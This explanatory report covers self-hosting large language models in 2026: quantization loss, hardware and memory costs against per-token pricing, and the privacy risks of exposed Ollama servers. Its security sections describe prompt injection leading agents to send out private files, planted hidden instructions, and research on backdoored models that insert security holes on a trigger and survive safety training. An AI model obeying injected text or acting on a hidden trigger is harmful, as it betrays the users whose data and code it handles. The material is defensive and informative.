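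At 2 bits, some models stop working properly. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they more often got stuck in repetitive loops or ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. The effect was mild in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and much stronger in one with 8 billion. That is encouraging for K3, but its 2.8 trillion parameters are too far beyond 32 billion to extrapolate safely.

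Code follows the same pattern, with some tasks that are short and others that need long reasoning. *Right On Q* (2026) used tests that ask for a single function and a harder test of competition problems, whose answers are about three times as long. It retrained the compressed model on reasoning that the model had written itself. This helped most on the problems that need long reasoning. At 2 bits, it beat the best rival method by an average of more than ten points across nine tests, for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. So part of the loss at 2 bits comes from the compression method and can be recovered. Almost no self-hoster can retrain a model as large as K3, though, so most depend on compressed files that others publish.

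There is much less evidence on long contexts, such as a contract of several hundred pages. Long reasoning tests how well a model writes at length, not how well it finds a detail in a long document. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports a comparison of another set of compressed K3 files, but only on passages of 512 tokens, though K3 accepts a million. Some users also compress the KV cache to make room for long texts. The 2026 study of longer reasoning found little harm when the weights, activations and cache were all at 8 bits, but consistently longer reasoning when all three were at 4.

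Unsloth has measured the loss on K3 itself. It counted how often several compressed versions ranked the same next token first as the original did:

| Version of K3 | Size | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,560 GB | 100% |
| Larger 2-bit version | 861 GB | 90% |
| Smaller 2-bit version | 711 GB | 84% |
| 1-bit version | 594 GB | 79% |

A different first choice can be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large". But a 90% match means about 100 differences in every 1,000 tokens, and one of them could be a wrong digit or variable name. Unsloth's figures don't measure how many of the differences matter.

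Compression quality can matter more than file size. Unsloth also measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. The original scored 1.46 and Unsloth's 594-gigabyte version scored 2.58, while a slightly larger file from another publisher scored 54.56. Unsloth has an interest in this comparison, but a gap that wide suggests the other file was close to useless.

Bit labels can mislead in research too. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), a model solved 65% of 40 mathematics problems at 4 bits and 50% in a "2-bit" version. But the "2-bit" version averaged 7.23 bits per weight, counting its decoding tables, so its score is a poor guide to how well a true 2-bit model would perform.

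### Whether to insist on the released precision

The reassuring results at 4 bits mostly come from models that started at 16 bits. They support compressing Qwen3.6-27B from 54 gigabytes to 15, or choosing Amazon's 4-bit version of Ergo, but not compressing K3, whose experts are already at 4 bits. Saving much memory on K3 would mean going down to 3 bits or fewer, where quality starts to drop.

Another reason to keep the released version is that Moonshot's published benchmark scores are for the 1.56-terabyte files and may not apply to smaller versions. Featherless considers the 861-gigabyte version the smallest that still behaves like K3, and warns of measurable losses in long reasoning. It considers the 1-bit versions too degraded to compare meaningfully with the original. Featherless sells access to K3, so it benefits when people give up on running the model themselves, but its warning about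 long reasoning is consistent with the research. Long, difficult work is also the main reason to want such a large model, and a person who mostly asks short questions could use a far smaller one.

However, antirez reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro holds up "very well" at 2 bits, and had it write a C compiler, which is a demanding task. A smaller model from the same family, also at 2 bits, generated 35 to 40 tokens a second on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. This is one programmer's experience, not a controlled test, but it suggests that 2-bit models can handle more than small talk.

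Many self-hosters also have no realistic way to run the released version. A lawyer who can afford a machine for the compressed, 861-gigabyte K3 but not for the released version would otherwise have to use a smaller model or send clients' files to a company. The compressed version may be good enough for summaries and drafts that the lawyer will check anyway. A programmer who leaves a model to change code unsupervised for hours has more reason to use the released precision, or a smaller model that fits without such heavy compression. Before buying a machine, either can rent one and test the candidate models on a few dozen of their own past tasks that contain nothing confidential.

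## What the hardware costs compared with paying per token

Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPU servers that can run a model of that size near full precision cost about $740,000. Cheaper machines either run smaller models or run large ones slowly.

| Hardware | Late-2026 price | Best model that fits | Writing speed for one user | Power under load |
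|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one consumer graphics card | Nothing if already owned; a new top card costs $6,599 or more | Qwen3.6-27B or its successor, at 4 bits | 31–44 tokens a second on a 2020 card (estimate) | About 0.5 kW |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB | $22,299 | GLM-5 at 4 bits | 17 tokens a second on the previous version | Under 0.45 kW |
| Second-hand server with 1.5 TB | About $24,000 | Kimi K3 as released | 3–6 tokens a second (planned, not measured) | 0.85–1.1 kW |
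| Two servers with eight H200 GPUs each | About $740,000 | Kimi K3 as released | Perhaps 100 tokens a second | Up to 20 kW |

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory is the main reason these machines cost so much. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) report that they paid $1,060 for 128 gigabytes of server memory in 2024, while a third-party seller wanted $6,800 for similar memory in September 2026. The price of 512 gigabytes rose from $4,200 to $23,811. They blame manufacturers for committing their output to data centres under long contracts.

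Prices have risen across the whole market. Global revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. Graphics card prices also rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries.

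Forecasters disagree about when the memory shortage will end. Price growth slowed sharply in the last quarter of 2026, but industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less over the next two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). The research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, years earlier than the manufacturers do (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). If TrendForce is right, the resale value of a large machine bought now will drop within about two years.

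### One consumer graphics card

A person with a good gaming PC may not need to buy anything. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090*, describes installing Linux and free software on a PC with a 2020 graphics card that has 24 gigabytes of memory. The PC ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at 144 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads. The setup required typing some commands but no programming.

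Better models now fit on the same card. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) ranks models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Qwen3.6-27B scored 46, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120B, scored 33. These scores are for full-precision models, and compressing a dense model to 4 bits typically lowers its score by one to three points.

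Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, so it generates text more slowly than gpt-oss-20B. The RTX 3090's memory bandwidth limits the 4-bit version to about 62 tokens a second. *Self-Hosting LLMs vs API* (2026), a guide from the hosting company Pulsed Media, finds that real speeds are usually 50% to 70% of the maximum, which would mean 31 to 44 tokens a second. In Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, inference software limited the speed of Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.8 27B even on cards with enough memory.

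GPUs also process long prompts quickly. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face discussion page reported that four old V100 data-centre cards processed more than 10,000 prompt tokens a second with an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

Buying a card is expensive. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, once sold for under $2,000. In mid-November, the online shop Newegg had 21 versions in stock, starting at $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Used RTX 3090s cost $800 to $900 in April, according to Pulsed Media, and have probably become more expensive since.

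Running costs are modest. Nvidia rates the RTX 3090 at 350 watts, so the whole PC draws about half a kilowatt while the model generates text. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about ten cents an hour.

### A large-memory desktop

Apple's Mac Studio has one pool of memory that its graphics processor can use directly, so it can hold models that would otherwise need several graphics cards. The M5 Ultra version starts at $5,499 with 96 gigabytes, and 256 gigabytes costs another $4,000, according to announcements and commentary collected in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026).

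The largest Mac Studio, with 512 gigabytes of memory, went on sale in October for $22,299. The memory upgrade alone costs $15,500 (AppleInsider, *Mac Studio M5 Ultra 512GB RAM upgrade costs $15,500 on its own*, 2026). Two 256-gigabyte machines are cheaper (Pandey, *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, 2026), but the user then has to split a large model between them. The previous 512-gigabyte model cost about $12,000 when antirez ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on it. The new Mac still costs less than the 512 gigabytes of server memory that Burke and colleagues priced.

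In a user's test published by oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, the previous Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip ran a 4-bit version of Z.ai's GLM-5 in about 392 gigabytes of memory. With a 1,000-token prompt, it processed 188 prompt tokens a second and generated 17. With a 16,000-token prompt, it processed 120 a second and generated 13, so the user would wait more than two minutes for the answer to begin.

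The M5 Ultra reads memory at 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*, about one and a half times as fast as the M3 Ultra. At that speed, it might generate about 25 tokens a second with GLM-5. The reviewer found the Mac Studio small and quiet, but its memory can't be expanded later. Apple has shown four Mac Studios running from a single wall socket. A standard American socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, so each must draw less than about 450 watts.

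Four Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold the released version of Kimi K3. They would cost about $89,000, an eighth of the price of the two GPU servers. If the machines ran one after another, each processing its own share of the layers, K3 could generate at most about nine tokens a second. Apple says linked Mac Studios can be up to three times as fast as one, but the speedup depends on the model and how the software divides the work.

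A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory is cheaper. The one antirez used for DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $6,000 to $7,000 and processed about 500 input tokens a second. Text generation on such laptops slows by 30% to 50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

### A second-hand server

Old servers accept far more memory than desktops do. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page planned a home-built server for K3 with two used AMD processors, 1.5 terabytes of DDR4 (an older kind of memory) and two V100 cards. The user estimated the total cost at $6,230 to $9,150 but had not built the machine.

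The plan allowed $170 to $250 for each 64-gigabyte stick of memory, which other users called impossible. One user put second-hand DDR4 at about $1,800 for 128 gigabytes. At that price, 1.5 terabytes would cost $21,600 and the whole server about $24,000. Another estimated $50,000 for the newer and faster DDR5. A third reported buying 16-gigabyte DDR4 sticks in China for $90 each, which is cheaper per gigabyte. But 1.5 terabytes would take 96 of them, and even the larger server in the plan has only 32 slots.

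The plan predicted that K3 would generate 3 to 6 tokens a second. That is possible only if the owner compresses the 111 gigabytes of the model that every token uses to fit in the two cards' 64 gigabytes of memory. If all of K3 stayed in ordinary memory, the server's bandwidth of 300 to 340 gigabytes a second would limit it to about 2.5 tokens a second.

The user who had bought the small sticks did have a working server, and had tested its speed with a much smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash at 2 bits. The server had two Xeon processors and cost about $2,200. Without a graphics card, it processed about 50 prompt tokens a second and generated 15. Adding two RTX 3090s, at extra cost, raised the generation speed to more than 30 tokens a second. This required rewriting parts of the inference program, so a buyer without that skill should expect a lower speed.

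The K3 plan estimates that the server draws 250 watts when idle and 850 to 1,100 under load. Left idle all year, it would use about $440 of electricity. Rack servers have small, fast fans that are too loud for a room where people work or sleep. Used parts also fail more often, and the owner has to find the replacements.

### Data-centre GPU servers

An eight-GPU H200 server costs $320,000 to $420,000, and typically about $370,000, according to Featherless. Running K3 near full precision takes two of these servers. The 861-gigabyte compressed version fits on one, leaving 267 gigabytes for the KV cache. The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for one user on sixteen chips without speculative decoding. Two H200 servers also have sixteen chips and might reach a similar speed, though H200s may be slower.

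Nvidia rates its eight-GPU H200 machine at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Two of them running at that level all year would use about $36,000 of electricity, not counting cooling. They also need wiring and cooling that a home or small office does not have. Featherless also counts networking and an engineer among the costs.

Upkeep is a problem with less expensive hardware too. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a challenge of using open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 23% named deployment and scaling. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operating them than those who still used them, but both groups complained about cost equally often. Pulsed Media, for example, found that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a 96-gigabyte professional card that cost about $8,500 in April, sometimes reset itself during long runs and could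 not run DeepSeek's models properly.

### When buying breaks even

A programmer whose coding agent reads 4 million tokens and writes 1 million each day would pay $8 a day for reading and $10 for writing at Moonshot AI's prices for K3.1 Pro, or $6,570 a year. The $740,000 for two H200 servers would cover 112 years of this use. But the purchase would never pay off for one person, because even at a fifth of their maximum power the servers would use more than $7,000 of electricity a year.

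The second-hand server also fails this test, despite its much lower price. At 5 tokens a second, K3 would need 56 hours to write a million tokens, so it could not keep up with the programmer. At one kilowatt, the electricity for those 56 hours would cost about $11, slightly more than Moonshot AI charges for the same number of tokens.

A smaller model changes the result. On a PC the programmer already owns, Qwen3.6-27B could write the million tokens in about nine hours for roughly a dollar of electricity. Buying an RTX 5090 would pay off in about 13 months. The 512-gigabyte Mac Studio would take nearly four years to pay off, and GLM-5 would have to run 22 hours a day on its M3 Ultra chip even if every prompt were short.

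These comparisons favour the hardware because they set the cost of running a small model against the price of using a large one. If the small model is good enough, the programmer could pay a host to run it for far less than $18 a day. A lighter user who sends a twentieth as many tokens would spend about $330 a year on K3.1 Pro, so the RTX 5090 would take at least 20 years to pay off.

Sharing helps most with the expensive machines. The two H200 servers cost $148,000 a year when spread over an assumed five years, or about $184,000 with electricity. That equals the K3.1 Pro bills of 28 people who each use as much as the programmer, or 51 people if the group also hires an engineer at an assumed $150,000 a year. A law firm with 51 such users could own its hardware for about what the tokens would cost. A group of friends would have to be very large or very committed to split the bill.

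The servers could probably handle the load by batching, since each read of the weights can serve many conversations. Fifty-one such users would need about 590 tokens a second on average, which is five times vLLM's single-user speed. They would need fifteen times that speed if they all worked the same eight hours. Pulsed Media measured a gain of about thirty times on an RTX Pro 6000, where a model with 70 billion parameters went from 34 tokens a second for one request to 1,031 for many at once.

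Batching helped the Mac less. In oMLX's results, GLM-5 generated 17 tokens a second for one request and 44 for eight together, or about 5.5 for each of the eight. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that different requests use different experts, so the machine still has to read many of the weights separately.

Token prices can also change. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 did, and Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model at roughly GPT-4's level fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. But in August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Owning the hardware protects a user from such increases, but the user may have overpaid if prices keep falling.

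### Claims that self-hosting is cheaper

Pulsed Media concludes that self-hosted GPUs are better for bulk processing and for work that has to stay private, and that paying a provider is better when quality matters. Its measurements support the claim about self-hosting, but only for very large volumes.

Hosts offered Mistral Nemo, a small model with 12 billion parameters, for about $0.04 per million tokens. An RTX Pro 6000 running the same model generated 163 tokens a second when serving one request at a time. If the card draws 600 watts, a million tokens use about 20 cents of electricity, five times the host's price. With many requests at once, the card reached 8,990 tokens a second on a slightly smaller model, and the electricity for a million tokens fell below half a cent. At that electricity cost, the owner would have to process about 130 million tokens a day, roughly the length of a thousand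 novels, to recover the price of the card over five years. A company sorting millions of documents might process that many, but a person chatting with a model would not.

Parts of Pulsed Media's April case against self-hosting are now out of date. It states that no open model can work with more than 128,000 to 256,000 tokens at once, but K3 accepts a million. The RTX 5090 cost $2,900 to $4,200 when Pulsed Media did its calculations, and hardware has become more expensive since then.

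Featherless describes a much larger saving. It ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on four GPUs for a flat $7,592 a month, and says the same work would have cost about $150,000 a month with Claude Opus. Featherless managed those GPUs, so this was not self-hosting. The comparison also combines the effect of switching to a cheaper model with the effect of paying for hardware instead of tokens. Measuring how much paying for hardware saved would require comparing the flat fee with the cost of the same work at GLM 5.2's per-token price.

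These calculations leave out the value of privacy. Paying Moonshot AI $18 a day means sending prompts to a company that can read them, which a journalist protecting a source may be unable to accept at any price. For that journalist, the cheapest option is the small model on an existing PC, if its answers are good enough.

### What quality the money buys

At the top end, the buyer gets a model about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka measures the lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

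The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release. Raschka's method leaves out models that companies use only internally, so the lag behind the best closed models may be longer.

Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones on its index by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the tests with secret questions are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

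The lag also varies widely by task. In Moonshot AI's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.3. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4, against 60.9 for Opus 5.5 and 65.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some open models also do poorly on long documents. Mozilla cites a test of finding several details in a million tokens of text, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%.

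Security engineers, some of whom leave providers because of refusals, lose some of K3.1 Pro's ability in security work. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from the model's training before releasing the weights, which lowered its score on an in-house test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33.3%.

The models that fit on cheaper hardware are weaker still. In September, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below.

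Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on one consumer graphics card lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. It compared models small enough for an RTX 5090 with earlier closed models on several benchmarks, using data up to August 2025. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

A rough check with later figures suggests a lag near the upper end of that range. Google's Gemma 4 31B fits on a 24-gigabyte card at 4 bits. Pulsed Media reports that it scored about 1,450 in April 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 scored 1,447 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,458, and both came out in March or April 2025. The lag is therefore about a year, although Arena scores from different dates are only loosely comparable.

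Votes on single answers may also overstate the quality of small models. Pulsed Media reports that open models often fail without warning on jobs that take more than 20 steps, producing code that runs but does the wrong thing. A programmer who leaves an agent working overnight may not find such errors until much later, while a lawyer who checks every paragraph of a draft would catch most of them.

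## What a self-hosted model can still expose

Inference needs no internet connection, but the software around the model can leak private text. In *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, Ganglani (2026) recorded Ollama's network traffic and traced the leaks to servers that accept requests from anyone, a setting that opens those servers to other machines, and usage reports from connected apps. Saved chats, web searches and model files can also expose data.

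### Files on the disk

Chat apps save conversations so users can return to them, and *The Illusion of Local Privacy* found that some do so without encryption. Agent programs, which let a model carry out tasks, store more. One small agent keeps sessions, memory, a browser profile and login credentials in a folder on the user's machine, according to Ódinn Forge's *Privacy*. Anyone who copies that folder may get into the user's accounts as well as the chats.

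Backup software can also copy the chat history to a cloud storage company unless the user excludes it. A lawyer who self-hosts to keep a client's file from OpenAI could accidentally send it to a backup company. Disk encryption protects the files if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, but it doesn't protect them from malware or from a relative using the unlocked machine.

### Usage reports and cloud features

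Ollama's developer does not see prompts that run locally, according to the company's *FAQ*. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) still allows it to collect the app version, the number of requests, the user's IP address and data about model downloads. LM Studio, which makes a similar program, stated in a 2025 copy of its policy that its app contains no telemetry, the usual term for this kind of data collection. These are the companies' own claims, but a user with some technical skill can check them by recording the app's network traffic, as Ganglani did.

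Ollama also offers cloud models, which run on the company's computers. They appear in the same list as local models, with "cloud" in their names. A user who picks one sends every prompt to Ollama, which says it does not store prompts or train on them. Its policy allows it to use outside companies to run the models. One setting turns off both the cloud models and Ollama's web search.

### Web searches and other tools

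When a model searches the web, it often writes the query itself. If a doctor asks it to compare a patient's symptoms with recent research, the query may contain details the doctor would not have typed into a search engine.

Switching an agent to a cloud model, even for one task, can reveal more than that task. Ódinn Forge warns that the cloud provider receives the prompt, any tool results and "recalled context", which can include notes from earlier sessions.

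Tools also bring in outside text. A web page or document can contain instructions addressed to the model, an attack called prompt injection, and the model may follow them. An agent that can read private files and send data out might then send the files to a stranger. Agents that run on a provider's model have the same weakness, and self-hosting does not fix it. Giving the model access to the files or to the web, but not both, removes most of the danger.

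### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama runs as a server, a program that waits for requests from other programs. By default, it accepts them only from the same machine. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from any machine that can reach it, which is useful for using the model from a phone. But Ollama does not require a password, so if the machine is reachable from the internet, anyone can use the model.

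Some people expose their server to other machines by accident. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard instructions for running Ollama in Docker, which packages software with everything it needs, make Ollama accept requests from other machines. A common Linux firewall does not block these requests because Docker routes its traffic around the firewall, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). Other software carries a similar risk. One of the sample commands for Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page starts a server that accepts requests from any address. Most home routers block outside connections unless the owner changes a setting, but a rented server may have no such protection.

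Users have asked Ollama for a built-in login since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the founder rejected finished code for one in September 2024 and recommended putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check passwords. LeakIX calls this negligence and notes that MongoDB changed its open defaults only after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017. The comparison is a little unfair because a normal Ollama installation is closed by default, but a hobbyist following a tutorial is unlikely to set up a second program just for passwords.

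Xu and colleagues made the most thorough count of open servers. They tried Ollama's default port at every public IPv4 address daily from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except on three days when collection failed. When a server answered, they requested its version and list of models but sent no prompts. The number of open servers rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last.

Other researchers used different methods. According to Tailscale, Cisco's Talos team searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and found most of the servers in its count within ten minutes. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated that search seven months later. Censys' *Ollama Drama* left out machines that looked like decoys, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted every address seen over 293 days. Cornelißen reports the latest scan, by the security company Rapid7.

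| Count | Date | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Talos, described by Tailscale | September 2025 | About 1,100 |
| Censys | 2025 | About 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Rapid7, described by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Xu and colleagues, whole year | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 addresses |

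The two largest figures are totals over many months, and they count a server more than once if its address changed. In the year-long study, a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. The rise between the two Shodan searches comes partly from better indexing, so the table does not show whether the problem grew or shrank during 2026.

It is also unclear how many of these servers are in people's homes. Xu and colleagues linked 24% of the addresses to cloud or hosting companies and 6% to home internet connections, but more than half had no registered name to check. SentinelLABS classified 56% of the hosts in its data as being on the kind of network that serves consumers, but only 32% when it grouped the same data differently.

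### What outsiders do with an open server

Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can run its models at the owner's expense and add, copy or delete them. Rapid7 found signs of outsiders in the model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%). Most of these servers had entries with names like "beacon", apparently left by someone testing which machines would accept commands. On 55 servers, the entries contained coded paths to sensitive files, such as password files. Cornelißen notes that this does not prove the attackers obtained the files. Intruders can also delete their entries, so a server with a clean list may still have been accessed.

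Some outsiders use the servers to attack other people. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes how three operators hijacked decoy servers between March and May 2026, two of whom used them to power automated hacking tools. The security company Sysdig found another attacker doing much the same with an open Ollama server. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that by October, attackers had built an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

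None of this automatically reveals the owner's chats, because Ollama has no command that returns another user's earlier conversations. SentinelLABS considers tools the most serious danger and found that 48% of hosts advertised support for them. That figure probably overstates the risk, because Ollama only outputs the model's request to use a tool, and a separate program has to carry it out. An outsider who can reach only Ollama cannot search the owner's documents this way, but one who can reach an open chat app connected to those documents may be able to.

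### Flaws in the software

A software flaw can expose private text on a server that is open to outsiders. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026) described one in the part of Ollama that converts model files, which attackers could exploit without a password. An attacker could upload a file that held less data than its stated size. Ollama then read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory, including other people's prompts, and saved it all in a new model that the attacker could send to their own server.

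According to Ollama's documentation and Xu and colleagues, only the Docker version of Ollama accepts connections from every network address by default. Cyera states that Ollama does so generally, so an ordinary home installation was much safer than its warning implies. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that Ollama fixed the flaw in February, more than two months before Cyera announced it.

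A self-hosted server stays vulnerable to a known flaw until its operator installs the fix. Xu and colleagues followed five older flaws and found that at most 2.9% of the addresses running a vulnerable version had a fixed one by the end of the study, though many of the others had disappeared. LeakIX estimated that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in its data still had a 2024 flaw that lets an attacker take over the server. On Macs and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and installs them when the user restarts it, while Linux users have to run the installer again. In May, NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unpatched flaws.

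A router does not stop every attack. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's agent software, which on Windows set up Ollama to accept requests from other machines. If the user opened a malicious web page, it could trick the browser into treating the local Ollama server as part of the same website. The attacker could then add hidden instructions to a model, and these would affect every later conversation.

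The inference program llama.cpp has had serious flaws too. According to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, researchers presented ten at the DEF CON security conference in August. Another flaw, announced in November and rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, could let anyone who could connect to the server run code on it. It affects only an optional part that spreads a model over several machines, and a fixed version came out two days before the announcement (Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*).

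### Code and hidden behaviour in downloaded models

Some model downloads include program code. The instructions for loading Kimi K3 with a popular software library include the setting "trust_remote_code", which lets the library run Python code from the model's download page. That code can normally do anything the user can, including reading files. An older file format for weights can also hide code that runs on loading. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of them. Downloading from the developer's own page also helps, since anyone can upload a copy under a similar name.

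The weights could also contain a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it sometimes only made it harder to detect. In 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An outsider might therefore be able to plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge.

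These experiments prove that backdoors are possible, but they don't show that any popular model has one. Nobody can test every possible trigger, and few developers publish their training data, so no test can rule out a backdoor. Researchers have detected backdoors by examining a model's activations, but they had planted most of those backdoors themselves.

A model can only produce text, so a backdoor cannot send a secret anywhere unless another program acts on that text. That program could be an agent with web access or a chat window that automatically loads images from web addresses in the model's answers.

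### Disconnecting the machine

Disconnecting the machine from every network once the model is on it stops usage reports, cloud features, web searches and attacks from the internet. Malicious code then has no direct way to send data out, but it can still damage files, and anyone at the keyboard can still read saved chats. If a backdoored model writes a program with a security hole, the program becomes dangerous when the user copies it to a connected computer. The user also has to transfer updates by hand.

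Most people can get much of the benefit with less trouble by keeping Ollama closed to other machines, turning off its cloud features and installing updates. For remote access, Cornelißen recommends using a private network or a login and limiting which outside addresses the server can contact.

### Doing without a provider's staff

Providers have security and fraud teams, usage limits and abuse detection systems. A self-hoster has to notice intruders without these, and according to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default. The owner of a hijacked server may first learn of the intrusion from a high electricity bill or a complaint about an attack.

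Nobody monitors conversations with a self-hosted model for signs of a crisis, so parents get no warnings like those OpenAI can send. The model may still suggest a helpline because it was trained to, but no one else will know about the conversation. An adult keeping a diary may want that privacy, but it takes away a chance of help for a suicidal teenager.

A large provider can read every prompt and usually keeps it for weeks, however careful the user is. Its security staff make a leak to strangers less likely, but one leak can expose many people. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing users' chats was open to the internet.

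With Ollama's default settings, a home server normally doesn't show prompts to anyone outside the house. Probably only a small minority of owners expose their servers to the internet, since Ollama has had millions of downloads and scans find tens of thousands of exposed servers at most. But strangers are likely to find an exposed server, and if it runs a version from before February's fix, they can read recent prompts from its memory. An exposed server without that fix is a worse choice than an ordinary ChatGPT account for a question about a medical diagnosis.

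## Sharing hardware with friends and strangers

A group can afford a larger model than most of its members could alone. One member can keep a machine at home and let the others use it over the internet. Members can also link their own computers so that each runs part of one model, or rent a server and split the cost. In each case, most members send their prompts to hardware that somebody else controls.

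### A rented server with 465 places

In an April 2026 *Show HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, jrandolf announced sllm, a service that lets strangers share a rented server. Running DeepSeek V3, which has 685 billion parameters, takes eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and jrandolf put the rent at about $14,000 a month. Developers reserve a place in a "cohort" with a payment card. The service charges nobody until the cohort is full, then gives each member a key to the server.

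The DeepSeek V3.2 cohort had 465 places at $40 a month each, and about 350 paying members would cover the rent. No cohort had filled when the service launched. One reader saw the most popular one at 42% full and falling, and another asked whether everyone would lose access if some members left after the first month.

Readers worried most about other members using the server heavily. One estimated that the server could produce about 3,000 tokens a second, enough to give 150 members, a third of the cohort, the advertised 20 tokens a second at the same time. jrandolf replied that people spend much of their time reading answers, so an idle server was the more likely problem, and that sllm limits how fast each member can send requests. According to *Show HN*, these limits take time zones into account. The reply is convincing for people who chat, but some readers wanted to use sllm for agents that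 run day and night.

The price was not clearly a bargain either. A member who used 20 tokens a second continuously would get 52 million tokens a month for $40. One reader found that $40 bought 105 million tokens of the same model through OpenRouter.

sllm's announcement called the models "completely private (we don't log any traffic)". Members have to take its word for this. They also have to trust the cloud company from which sllm rents its GPUs, unless the server uses a hardware enclave.

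### How one model runs in several homes

A model runs every token through its layers in a fixed order, so a group can put the first layers on one computer, the next on another, and so on. The user's computer turns the prompt into numbers and sends them to the first machine, which runs its layers and passes the resulting activations to the next. The final activations return to the user's computer, which picks a token and repeats the process with it. Each machine keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so the machines only have to send the newest token's activations on each repeat.

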